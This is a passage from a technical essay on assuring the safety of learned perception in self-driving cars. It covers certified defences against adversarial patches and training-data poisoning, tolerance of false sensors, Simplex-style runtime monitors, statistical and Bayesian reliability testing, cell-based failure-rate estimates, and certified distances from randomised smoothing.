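Certification raises the error rate on untouched signs from 0.8 to 6.3 per cent. Under the attack in this test, the best defence reduces the total number of errors only if more than about 38 per cent of signs carry a hostile patch. That attack was fairly mild, because Saxena and colleagues placed each patch at random. If an attacker could always fool the undefended network and also defeat the defended one on every uncertified sign, the defence would reduce total errors only when more than about 8 per cent of signs carried a patch. Few roads have that many patched signs. A count of tolerated patches does not reflect this trade-off, so a manufacturer that advertised the count alone could sell a car that misreads more signs than an undefended one.

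A certified label can also be wrong. In the experiment, the correct label for every sign was known, so the certified 60 per cent were correct by definition. A car on the road has no correct label to compare against. It can check only that all 666 labels agree, and they could all misread a worn 80 sign as 30.

Pixel and patch counts suit causes that affect only part of an image, such as dead pixels in the camera, a spot of mud on the lens or a sticker. Dusk and fog change nearly every pixel, so the count exceeds any useful value of r. There is also no unaltered original to compare with, because the camera took only the dusk or fog image.

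### Forged training images

Someone could also tamper with the detector by adding bad images or labels to its training data. Deep partition aggregation limits the damage by splitting the data into groups, training a separate network on each, and having the networks vote. If every image has a permanent serial number that determines its group, an altered image can affect only one network's vote.

Suppose developers split 100,000 images into 250 groups of 400. For one object in front of the car, 150 networks vote "pedestrian", 60 vote "cyclist" and the other 40 are divided among other labels. At worst, each altered image turns one "pedestrian" vote into a "cyclist" vote, which narrows the lead by two. After 45 alterations the vote is 105 to 105, so the outcome depends on the rule for ties. With a votes for the winner and b for another label, the winner survives k altered images, where:

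k = (a − b − t) ÷ 2, rounded down

Here t is 0 if a tie goes to the winner, which gives 45, and 1 if it goes to the other label, which gives 44. With more than two labels, the developers calculate k for each rival and take the smallest value, because the tie rule may favour a rival that has slightly fewer votes.

The same rule covers added and deleted images, provided the other images keep their serial numbers. Some developers instead assign images to groups by content, so that file order does not matter. An edited image may then move from one group to another, which counts as two alterations.

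The certificate also requires that training be repeatable, so that the same 400 images always produce the same network, and that the groups share nothing an attacker could alter. If all 250 networks start from one ready-made network, a flaw in it affects every vote, as does a script that shifts every box ten pixels to the left. These are common-cause failures, which the formula assumes do not occur.

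Splitting the data makes each network weaker, since it learns from 400 images instead of 100,000. Developers could strengthen the networks by using only 50 groups of 2,000 images, but then even a unanimous vote could withstand no more than 25 alterations.

Unlike the risk figures for voting detectors, the certificate does not require the networks to make independent errors. It holds even if they all miss the same people, so a high count is a poor sign that the label is right. If few of the 100,000 images show people in dark coats at dusk, 240 of the 250 networks might vote "no person" for an image of such a person, and 10 might vote "pedestrian". The formula then gives 115, a much stronger certificate than in the first example, although the answer is wrong and dangerous. The same guarantee means that the developers could correct any 115 images in the training set without changing that answer.

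### Sensors that send false readings

The last kind of unit is a whole sensor. The rule that 2k + 1 sensors tolerate k false ones assumes that they all measure the same thing. Cars usually combine sensors that measure different things, and the control system estimates the car's state, such as its position and speed, from all of them. Control engineers call this task "secure state estimation" when some of the sensors send false readings.

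If the true readings are exact, the system can recover the state despite any k false sensors if and only if removing any 2k sensors would leave enough to determine the state.

The rule is necessary because without it, two different states could produce the same readings on every sensor outside some set of 2k. If the car is in the first state, half of the sensors in that set can send the readings for the second state, and if it is in the second state, the other half can send the readings for the first. All the readings are the same in both cases, so no method can tell the states apart. The impossibility proof for three Byzantine generals uses the same kind of argument.

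The rule is also sufficient. The system looks for a state that matches all but at most k of the sensors, and the true state always does. If two states both passed, they would agree on the readings of all but at most 2k sensors. Those remaining sensors determine the state, so the two states must be the same.

The count depends on what each sensor measures as well as on how many there are. A position sensor also reveals the car's speed over successive readings, but a wheel-speed sensor never reveals where the car started. Five sensors can therefore have three different levels:

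| Position sensors | Wheel-speed sensors | False sensors tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |

In the last arrangement, one position sensor might place the car 50 metres further along the road than the other. Both positions advance at the speed the wheels report, so nothing reveals which one is wrong.

Sensor readings are never exact, and a sensor can be wrong by a little more than its usual error without standing out, so in practice the system can recover the state only approximately. The rule also counts each faulty sensor separately, even when several share a cause. One radio transmitter that imitates navigation satellites can mislead every satellite receiver on the car, so a single attack can use up the whole allowance of faulty sensors.

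Applying the rule requires an equation for what each sensor should read in a given state. Engineers have such equations for pressure, position and speed, but not for how a pedestrian will look to a camera. For a learned component that combines several sensors, they can apply the method of masks by blanking out whole sensors instead of parts of an image. If a network takes input from five sensors and gives the correct label with any one or two of them blanked out, which takes 15 labels to check, the same proof shows that it tolerates one false sensor. The network then has to recognise a pedestrian from any three of its sensors, which is hard if only one of the five is a camera.

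A sensor that accurately reports a poor view does not count as false, so even a design that tolerated nine false sensors out of twenty would have had nothing to correct on the Uber car in Tempe.

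## Can a fault-tolerant design be built around a learned component that gets no credit?

An engineer who cannot say how often a car's learned pedestrian detector is wrong can assume that it may be wrong at any moment, in the worst possible way, and design the rest of the car to stay safe anyway. Conventional parts check the detector and take over when necessary, and the fault count covers only those parts. The car still uses the detector in normal driving, but the detector gets no credit, meaning that no safety claim depends on its being right.

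Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is slow, simple and proved correct, and the other is fast but too complicated to prove. A small proved program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the answer is always correct however bad the fast program is. Sha had set out the general architecture, called Simplex, in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

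### How Simplex works

A program can easily check whether a list is in order, but it usually can't tell whether a steering command is the right one. Sha's solution is to judge the state that the command would lead to. Engineers first work out the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which a simple backup controller can keep the system safe. At each step:

1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
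2. The monitor predicts where the command would take the system before the next check, allowing for the largest errors its measurements could contain.
3. If every predicted state lies inside the recoverable region, the switch passes the command on.
4. Otherwise the switch gives control to the backup, and gives it back once the system has recovered.

If the system starts inside the region, it never leaves, because every command that passes the check keeps it there, and so does the backup. This argument doesn't depend on any property of the complex controller, so the system would stay safe even if that controller sent random commands.

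The argument still needs facts about everything except the learned component. The backup has to work from every state in the region, and the monitor's measurements have to be accurate to within the stated error. Sha adds three conditions: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple parts, the simple parts always run on time, and they work correctly despite every fault in the fault model.

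Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The first controller should keep the aircraft within the limits where the second could keep it stable. Much of the difficulty is defining those limits. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that the switching rule can be only as good as the engineers' description of this recoverable region. If they describe it too cautiously, the backup takes over unnecessarily.

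### A braking monitor without learning

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim et al., 2022) applies the pattern to a car. The backup is an emergency brake, and the recoverable states are those in which the car can stop before it reaches an obstacle. The monitor uses lidar and an older, non-learned geometric method. Lidar points on a flat road form a line with little slope. The slope changes sharply where a beam hits a solid object, and the method marks the point as an obstacle if the change exceeds ten degrees.

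The monitor does not need to know what the obstacle is. To avoid a collision, a car only has to know which parts of the road are occupied, so the monitor can treat a person, a bicycle and a fallen box alike. This makes the task simple enough for Bansal and colleagues to prove how tall an obstacle must be for the monitor to detect it at a given distance. From that distance they derive a speed limit. If D is the distance available for stopping, a the car's deceleration and L the computing delay, then the highest safe speed v satisfies:

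D = v × L + v² ÷ (2a)

In their simulation, a is 7.5 metres per second squared, L is a hundredth of a second, and the obstacle is 0.75 metres tall, like the back of a saloon car. The limit is 17.71 metres per second, or about 40 mph. At that speed the car needs 21 metres to stop. The lidar's range in clear air is 100 metres, but detection of so low an obstacle is guaranteed only at short distances. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range to about a tenth and dense fog to about a hundredth. By the same formula, the car could travel at about 27 mph in haze and 8 mph in fog.

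In tests on recordings of real traffic in clear weather, an automatic comparison flagged 163 of 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision as possibly missed by the method. Manual inspection traced 153 of these to inaccurate labels and the other 10 to one vehicle that the method had split into two boxes, so the method had missed none of the obstacles. The same vehicles appear in successive frames, so this is much weaker evidence than 7,565 separate encounters would be. In simulations where obstacles were deleted from the learned detector's output, the car with the monitor had the same outcomes below the speed limit as a car that braked from the first instant. Above the limit, the car with the monitor crashed more often.

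The guarantee covers obstacles standing still or moving away, so it applies to a person standing in the road but not to a child who runs out from between parked cars. It also depends on what triggers the monitor. The monitor of Bansal and colleagues brakes only for obstacles missing from the learned detector's list. In Tempe, Uber's software had the woman on its list but predicted her path wrongly, so a monitor with this rule might not have braked.

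### What happens to the fault count

In the braking car, the detector and the monitor both have to miss an obstacle before the car hits it. A simple count of channels would therefore credit the pair with tolerating one fault. If the detector gets no credit, engineers treat it as having failed before the count begins, and look for the smallest set of conventional faults that then causes a crash:

level k: for every set F of at most k faulty conventional units, the safety property holds whatever the learned component does

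With one monitor and one backup brake, a fault in either is enough to defeat the protection, so the car has level 0. To reach level 1, it needs two monitors, each with its own lidar, computer and power supply, and two brake systems that can each stop the car within the assumed distance. Adding a second or third learned detector would not raise the level.

The choice of fault model can make this easier. If the brakes come on whenever a monitor's signal stops, losing the signal causes a needless stop instead of a crash, and only a monitor that wrongly reports a clear road counts against the allowance. That fault may stay hidden for months while the detector performs well, like the latent failures that the FAA limits in aircraft. A car with one monitor and an uncredited detector would then have no credited protection, so its makers would need to test the monitor frequently.

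Assurance levels allow the same arrangement. When carmakers divide a Level D requirement into a Level D part and a part developed under ordinary quality management, the claim rests entirely on the Level D part. In the car, that part would be the monitor and backup.

The count is still valid only within the monitor's stated conditions. For example, two lidars with separate power supplies can both lose most of their range in the same fog.

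### Minimising trust or earning it

Bloomfield and Rushby call this approach the dependability perspective. Engineers aim to trust learned parts as little as possible and surround them with guards, which are simpler parts they know how to assure. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with the trustworthiness perspective, in which engineers seek assurance for the learned part itself through careful training, analysis, testing and internal restrictions.

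With a guard, developers can retrain the network without redoing the safety proof, because the proof does not depend on the network. But a guard protects only against the hazards its designers foresaw. A simple emergency brake addresses forward collisions, while one study sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. San Francisco has also reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency crews without hitting anything. A lidar that detects solid objects could not prevent these incidents, though a better network might.

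The case against relying on the network is that nobody has yet justified a strong enough claim about any network. Bloomfield and Rushby note that methods for guaranteeing that small changes to an image will not change a network's output have worked only for fairly simple systems, and that accurate perception requires more than this guarantee. They also criticise some work on trustworthiness for not realistically assessing how much harm is possible and how much confidence is needed.

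They regard the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum, and a design can use both, as nuclear plants do. An operational system runs the plant efficiently. A limitation system intervenes early to keep it running within safe bounds. If both fall short, a shutdown system stops the plant, and the safety claim rests on that system. Similarly, a car could have a learned driving system, a second learned system concerned only with safety, and a conventional emergency brake. The second system would need to support only the modest claim that emergency braking is rare. If that claim were wrong, passengers would experience more abrupt stops. The brake would have to meet the full safety requirement in either case.

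### When the monitor has to recognise people

A guard for a drone that must stay inside a fixed area needs only the drone's position, which conventional navigation supplies. Guarding a pedestrian detector is much harder, because the guard needs the pedestrians' positions. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, explains why this problem is common. If a conventional system could determine the right answer for every input, engineers would use it instead of the learned one.

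Engineers could put a network in the monitor too, but then the monitor would need the assurance they could not provide for the detector. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) kept learning out of the guards in their model safety case for this reason. Engineers also cannot rely on the detector's own confidence score. Adelard warns against treating such scores as probabilities or using them in reliability calculations, and a score the network computes can be wrong for the same reasons as its answer.

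The first of three ways to reduce the problem is to give the monitor different sensors and a simpler task, as Bansal and colleagues do with lidar. This works for solid objects that stand still. A monitor that protects the child between the parked cars has to predict movement, and a good prediction depends partly on whether the object is a child or a bin. If engineers use a second, differently trained network for this, they still have to show how often both networks miss the same person.

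The second is to narrow the operating domain. A shuttle bus on its own fenced track may need no pedestrian detector. For ordinary roads, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several guards, each for a small set of conditions. Radar with emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while cameras with conventional image processing and speed control might suit motorways. The system then needs another unit to recognise which conditions apply, and that unit can also fail. Adelard cautions that a guard that confines a learned system to inputs engineers have already tested removes much of the reason for using a learned system.

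Engineers can also choose tasks whose outputs are easier to check than to produce. A learned system that designs parts can make many bad proposals if a conventional simulator reliably rejects them. The pedestrian detector's output is easier to check only when it reports a person. If it reports one 30 metres ahead, the car can check whether the lidar shows anything there. The dangerous output is an empty list, which the monitor can check only by searching the whole road itself.

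### Borrowing from the learned layer

A safety layer that treats every solid object as a threat brakes for things the car would have passed safely. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this unnecessary braking in *Synergistic Simplex* by letting the safety layer use one output of the learned layer, its estimate of where the lanes are. When the learned layer fails to report an obstacle, the safety layer brakes if the obstacle is in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator if it is in the next lane, and ignores it if it is further away. Conventional safety practice forbids this because a mistake in the learned layer could then disable the safety layer that monitors it.

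Under their main theorem, the borrowing is acceptable when the borrowed function and the one the monitor checks are independent, meaning neither depends on the other's output. Then, if the obstacle detector fails and the lane estimate is correct, the system is as safe as it was without the borrowing. A further theorem rules out borrowing from any step that feeds the obstacle detector, such as image-cleaning software, because one fault there could mislead both the detector and the monitor.

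The guarantee no longer holds if both learned functions fail. Suppose a lane fault leads to an unsafe action with probability 0.5, a missed obstacle does so with probability 0.8 when no safety layer intervenes, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer with probability 0.5. When both faults are present, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of an unsafe action:

| Design | Probability of an unsafe action |
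|---|---|
| Learned layer alone | 0.9 |
| Safety layer that borrows lane estimates | 0.7 |
| Safety layer that borrows nothing | 0.5 |

Bansal and colleagues reply that the older design did not guarantee safety in this case either, and that a car with faulty lane detection is in danger anyway. They compare assuming correct lanes to the usual assumption that the brakes work. But engineers can assure brakes by conventional means, which is harder to do for lane detection. The assumption also changes the fault count, because the lane detector now gets credit, though the obstacle detector still gets none. If engineers treated the lane detector as already failed, the car would not reach even level 0. Both functions also use the same cameras and lidar, so bad conditions could degrade them together even though neither uses the other's output.

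The evaluation ran each design ten times in each of two situations, in a driving simulator with stationary obstacles, clear daylight and no other traffic. With an undetected obstacle in the car's own lane, the learned system without a safety layer crashed every time, and both designs with a safety layer stopped every time. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, no design crashed. The learned system completed every run without a safety layer, one in ten with the older safety layer, and seven in ten with the safety layer that had lane information.

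In a separate simulator, the safety layer also sent the missed obstacle's location to the driving software so that the software could plan a path around it. The car finished the route in 29 of 39 runs. The two improvements have not yet run together in one system, because the network in the first simulator could not accept this information.

### The price of needless stops

Even a very low rate of false alarms adds up. Suppose a monitor checks the road ten times a second and wrongly reports an obstacle once in a million checks. At 36,000 checks an hour, it causes a false emergency stop about every 28 hours of driving, or 13 times a year in a car driven an hour a day. A level 1 design with two monitors, either of which can brake, would cause about 26 a year. A two-out-of-three vote would remove nearly all of these false stops if false alarms were independent, but it requires a third lidar and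 computer, and still tolerates only one monitor that wrongly reports a clear road.

Engineers could instead make the monitor wait until it has seen an obstacle in three successive checks. That adds 0.2 seconds to the delay L and lowers the safe speed in Bansal and colleagues' example from about 40 mph to 36. Uber's one-second pause before emergency braking was a much larger delay of this kind.

The driving software also has to account for the monitor. A manoeuvre that is safe but close to the monitor's threshold may trigger the brakes partway through, so Bloomfield and Rushby expect the software to sometimes choose a worse route.

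A needless stop can also cause the harm the monitor is meant to prevent. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues list overzealous guards among the flaws that could make the wider system unsafe. The drivers who died in the Philadelphia crash were in stationary cars on a motorway, so a monitor that halts a car in a fast lane may expose its passengers to the same danger. A better backup would steer to the hard shoulder, but it would have to know where the lanes are.

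## Can failure rates or margins take the place of fault counts?

Conventional monitors can protect a car against some of its pedestrian detector's mistakes. For the rest, engineers need a claim about the detector itself, and a fault count does not suit it, because the detector can miss people when nothing is broken. Engineers already grade some parts by failure rate or by margin, which is how far normal use is from the point of failure. Both can vary by degree, as the detector's errors do.

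### What a failure rate has to state

For a component that acts on demand, the failure rate is the probability that it fails the next time it has to act. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about this rate is valid only with a clear definition of failure, a stated set of operating conditions and documented evidence.

Developers usually count a pedestrian as detected if the detector's box overlaps the correct box by enough, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A box of the right size that sits a quarter of its width to one side scores 0.75 ÷ 1.25, or 0.6, which is a detection if the threshold is 0.5 but a miss if it is 0.7. In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues therefore want one threshold for every pedestrian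 detector in automated cars. They also suggest separate results for people 10 to 20 metres away and 30 to 50 metres away, because a car needs about 10 metres to brake from 30 km/h and 29 metres from 50 km/h.

The operating conditions enter through the operational profile, which states how often each kind of input occurs in use. If Op(x) is the probability that the next input is x, and wrong(x) is 1 when the detector gets x wrong and 0 otherwise, the failure rate is:

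p = the sum, over all inputs x, of Op(x) × wrong(x)

The same detector therefore has different failure rates in different places.

The evidence has to show what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a braking monitor that makes 50,000 decisions in one narrow set of conditions, with two needless interventions and two missed ones. If the log records only "four failures", an assessor can't tell how many were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad show that claims from such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously. Needless interventions are also hard to identify. If the car brakes and nobody gets hurt, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually with a simulator.

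### The cost of proof by testing

Suppose a detector misses each person with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it finds n people in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below p, a tester needs enough people to make a perfect score at that rate only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Claiming fewer than one miss in 1,000 therefore requires testing about 3,000 people with no misses, and claiming fewer than one in a million requires about 3 million. If the detector misses one person during the test, the first claim requires about 4,700 people.

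Even the smaller test is hard to carry out. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that testers must choose the cases at random from an accurate operational profile and judge every result correctly. Fifty images of the same man crossing the same road are closer to one independent test case than to fifty.

The aviation limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A system tested for 115,000 years without a failure has only an even chance of running another 115,000 years without one. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it meets the limit takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, do not consider the limit excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years.

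Self-driving cars present a similar difficulty. American roads have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider a target of one death per billion miles for self-driving cars. Showing by driving alone that cars meet this target would take 3 billion miles without a death, or more than 11 years for a thousand cars driving day and night at 30 mph. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may demand cars 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers.

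Testers usually repair the faults they find, and engineers have hoped that this would shorten testing. In a reliability growth model, they plot how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extend the curve to predict the rate after the next repair. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied such a model to six experimental programs, with a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Finding the last bug that had to be removed to meet that target would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

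Butler and Finelli found that the target was achievable for one kind of system. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes about 16 months. An emergency brake is a little like this, because people seldom step in front of any one car, so a simulator could run many years of encounters in a short time. But the result would depend on how closely the simulated people and streets resembled real ones.

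Debugging has diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini show this with test data from a command and control system. When its average time to the next failure was 289 time units, testers had run it for 22 times that long. When the average reached 1,054, they had run it for about 70 times that long. In data from other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years.

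A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much harm that fault might do. Confidence in the repaired program seems to require another long run without failure. This is a serious problem for a learned detector, because retraining it to recognise scooters may change all its weights, including those that helped it recognise children. Pan and colleagues say that evidence expires when the model, its data or its tools change, and that developers must retest whatever the change affects.

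IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing of software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends it at Level 4 but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### How prior confidence reduces testing

These calculations assume that the tester starts out knowing nothing about the software. An assessor who has examined its design knows more and can use Bayesian statistics to take that knowledge into account. The assessor states a prior, a set of probabilities for how reliable the software might be, and then updates it with the test results. But evidence rarely justifies a complete prior. For example, the assessor may be 90 per cent confident that a program has no faults but have no idea how often it would fail if it had one.

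Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor specify only the part of the prior that the evidence supports. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the method considers every complete prior consistent with that part and reports the result for the least favourable one. The result is conservative only for the given claim and test record, since a different claim has a different worst case.

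Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, gives the formula behind the method. If c is the confidence that the software has no faults and q is its probability of failure on each demand if it has some, then:

P(no failure in n demands) = c + (1 − c) × (1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays at c. Suppose the software has already survived r demands. The probability that it survives another m is:

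[c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ʳ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ʳ]

The assessor does not know q, so uses the value that gives the lowest answer. If q were large, the first r demands would probably have exposed the fault, and if it were tiny, the fault would seldom cause a failure later, so the worst value is in between. With c at 90 per cent and m ten times r, the lowest answer is about 93 per cent. A tester with no prior confidence, using the rule behind the even chance in the aviation example, would get r ÷ (r + m), or about 9 per cent.

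Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the gain as a factor of ten, meaning that a well-assured system that has run for n hours without failure is likely to run for another 10n. They combine this with gradual deployment. A new aircraft type flies relatively few hours in its first year, perhaps 100,000 across the fleet, so 10,000 hours of testing can support confidence for that period. The first year's record then supports confidence in the second, and so on. One objection is that the earliest passengers accept a higher estimated risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethical provided that the risk is tolerable from the start.

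Most of the 93 per cent comes from the prior, because the formula would give 90 per cent with no testing, so anyone who doubts the prior has reason to doubt the result. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied software whose successes and failures may come in runs. They found that operational testing is futile without enough confidence beforehand, because even good results eventually lower confidence that the system is reliable enough. In some cases a perfect record gave less confidence than a record with a few failures. This may be because a system that fails in clusters can also produce an unbroken run of successes before its first cluster.

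A pedestrian detector may well fail in clusters, for example every evening. Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that, in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

### Where would a detector's prior come from?

Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper lists some common grounds for a prior: long successful operation elsewhere, in-depth code analysis, and the quality of the development process. Rushby adds that confidence in the absence of faults depends on requirements, a visible design and development records, whereas a learned component has only its training data.

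Another problem is that the usual prior expresses a confidence, c, that the software never fails. Nobody can have that confidence in a detector, so c is zero. The formula then guarantees nothing, however long the test, because the detector may only have been lucky so far.

The assessor could replace "has no faults" with "misses fewer than one person in 10,000". The mathematics still works, but the assessor would need a reason to be 90 per cent confident of the new claim before the test. Years of good results from an earlier version would help only if someone could show that retraining had not made the detector worse. Another possible reason is trust that the network generalises correctly from its training data. Rushby calls that trust arguable and says nobody really knows how to measure whether the data cover every situation.

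Engineers could also place the prior on a conventional monitor, which has requirements and a design to examine. If the detector misses one person in 1,000 and the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the monitor has no faults, the probability that both miss a person is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. This holds only for people whom a fault-free monitor would detect, and a child who runs into the road may not be one of them.

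### Estimating the rate cell by cell

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate a classifier's failure rate from many small regions of its input space. They suggest that such estimates could supply the prior that Bayesian methods need. Their model works as follows:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label.
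2. Estimate from collected data how often inputs from each cell occur in use.
3. Feed random inputs from each cell to the network and record the share it gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency and add up the results.

In symbols, with Opᵢ as the frequency of cell i and λᵢ as its error rate, the failure rate is:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Dong and colleagues' simplest example is a problem set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network has to label points on a square. They divided the square into 62,500 cells. A plain average over the cells gave an error rate of 0.30 per cent, but the weighted sum was 0.49 per cent, because the network made most of its mistakes in the middle of the square, where points were common.

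Images have far too many cells to test. A picture 256 pixels wide and high has almost 200,000 colour values, so Dong and colleagues use another network to compress each picture to a few numbers. They estimate frequencies from the compressed pictures and test only a sample of the cells. They tried this on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). For each set they compared an ordinary network with one trained on images that a program had altered to fool it, a method known as adversarial training:

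| Data and training | Errors on ordinary test data | Failure rate estimated by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Points on a square | 1.8 per cent | 0.49 per cent |
| Digits, ordinary training | 2.4 per cent | 0.047 per cent |
| Digits, adversarial training | 2.1 per cent | 0.018 per cent |
| Photographs, ordinary training | 8.5 per cent | 32 per cent |
| Photographs, adversarial training | 16 per cent | 9.7 per cent |

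For the photographs, the two measures rank the networks in opposite orders. The ordinary network makes about half as many errors on untouched photographs, but its estimated failure rate is three times as high. The difference comes from the altered images inside each cell, where any colour value may shift by up to a tenth of its full range. Dong and colleagues assume all these alterations are equally likely. If a real camera seldom produces them, the ordinary test may be the better guide.

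For the points and the digits, the estimates are well below the test errors, by a factor of about 50 for the ordinary digit network. If the test data are typical of real use, the model's estimates are too low. One possible reason is that many cells contain no labelled data. Dong and colleagues label those cells by a majority vote of the network's outputs, so a network that is consistently wrong in such a cell appears to be right.

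The model did better on a medical tool that helps hospitals decide whether to admit cancer patients with Covid-19. The tool takes only 11 inputs, and the model's estimate matched the result of 100,000 direct random samples.

Dong and colleagues also applied the model to two robots. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate of a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six kinds of object, including a pipe and its docking cage. For a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign, adversarial training cut average precision, a score on which 1 is perfect, from 0.99 to 0.80 on test images, and the estimates suggested that this loss could outweigh the benefit. The estimates cover only whether the robots named an object correctly, not whether they located it, noticed it in time or kept track of it.

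### When the environment changes

The weighted sum makes it possible to calculate what happens when a detector moves to a new place. The detector that misses 15 per cent of people at dusk and 0.26 per cent of everyone else has an average miss rate of 1 per cent if 5 per cent of encounters happen at dusk. In a northern city in winter, where the share might be 30 per cent, the figure is:

0.30 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.0026 = 0.047, or 4.7 per cent

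The network is the same, but its failure rate is almost five times as high. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and use a growth model to predict its reliability in another. The cell method partly solves this, because engineers can keep the error rates for the cells and estimate only the new frequencies, using unlabeled recordings from the new city. Dong and colleagues suggest updating the frequencies while the system is in use and watching for sudden changes.

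The method can't help with things that were missing from the original data, such as a new kind of scooter. It also can't help if the developers have no idea how common dusk will be, in which case they can claim only the rate for the worst condition, 15 per cent. They could instead set a limit for every condition, but each limit needs its own test. Showing at most one miss in 1,000 in each of ten conditions takes about 30,000 people, instead of 3,000 for a single limit.

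### Margins: strength instead of spares

Spacecraft designers have an alternative to fault counts for parts that they cannot sensibly duplicate. NASA exempts the main structure, pressure vessel walls and pressurised pipes from its requirement to tolerate a failure, but designers must control the hazard through a defined process, with approved standards and margins that allow for the lack of a backup. The methods NASA lists include a strict factor of safety (the load that would break a part divided by the greatest load expected in use), special controls on production, tests that age parts faster than normal, and inspection of each item's critical features.

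If a bridge would collapse under 120 tonnes and its operator allows no more than 40, its factor of safety is 3. The number is useful because weight has a physical scale on which more is always worse. The operator can weigh a lorry before it crosses, and engineers can load sample beams until they break. Bridges with factors of 2 and 3 can be ranked if the same standard applies to both.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why software has no equivalent of a physical safety margin. Software fails under specific, non-obvious combinations of events, which seldom involve too much of any one kind of stress. For example, a program that works for inputs of 10 and 12 may fail for 11.

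### The certified distance

Researchers have nevertheless tried to give neural networks a margin. The certified distance of an image is a distance within which somebody has proved that no change to the image alters the network's label. Other certificates count changed pixels, but this one limits the total size of the change. Researchers commonly measure it in one of two ways:

- **Largest change:** the greatest change to any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.
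- **Overall distance:** the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.

Such proofs are hard to obtain at useful distances. Dong and colleagues ran a verification program on one selected image for each of their four digit and photograph networks, using the same cell sizes as in their reliability model, and it could not certify any of them. Random sampling estimated that fewer than one in a billion billion altered versions of the image would fool three of the networks, but that 42 per cent would fool the fourth, the ordinary photograph network. A certificate has to exclude every exception, so we can infer little about the failure rate when certification fails.

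Randomised smoothing reaches larger networks by changing what they do. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and takes the most common label. If σ is the size of the noise and at least a share p of the noisy copies would get the winning label, with p above one half, the certified overall distance is:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. Changing the image by a distance d shifts all its noisy copies by d. In the worst case, this lowers the winning label's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d ÷ σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

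With σ at 0.25 and p at 99 per cent, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. A 224 × 224 pixel image has about 150,000 colour values. A change of 0.58 spread evenly over them alters each by about 0.0015, less than half the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73, about three times the certified limit. Developers can certify a larger distance by adding more noise, but the noise also makes the pedestrian harder to see.

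### Distance between images does not track danger

Even a much larger certified distance would not work like a bridge's margin, because a harmless change to a picture can be larger than a dangerous one. In a million-pixel picture of a road, a distant pedestrian might fill 200 pixels. Painting her out by changing each of her colour values by 0.3 moves the picture an overall distance of about 7. Brightening the whole picture by 0.02, which a driver would hardly notice, moves it about 35, or five times as far.

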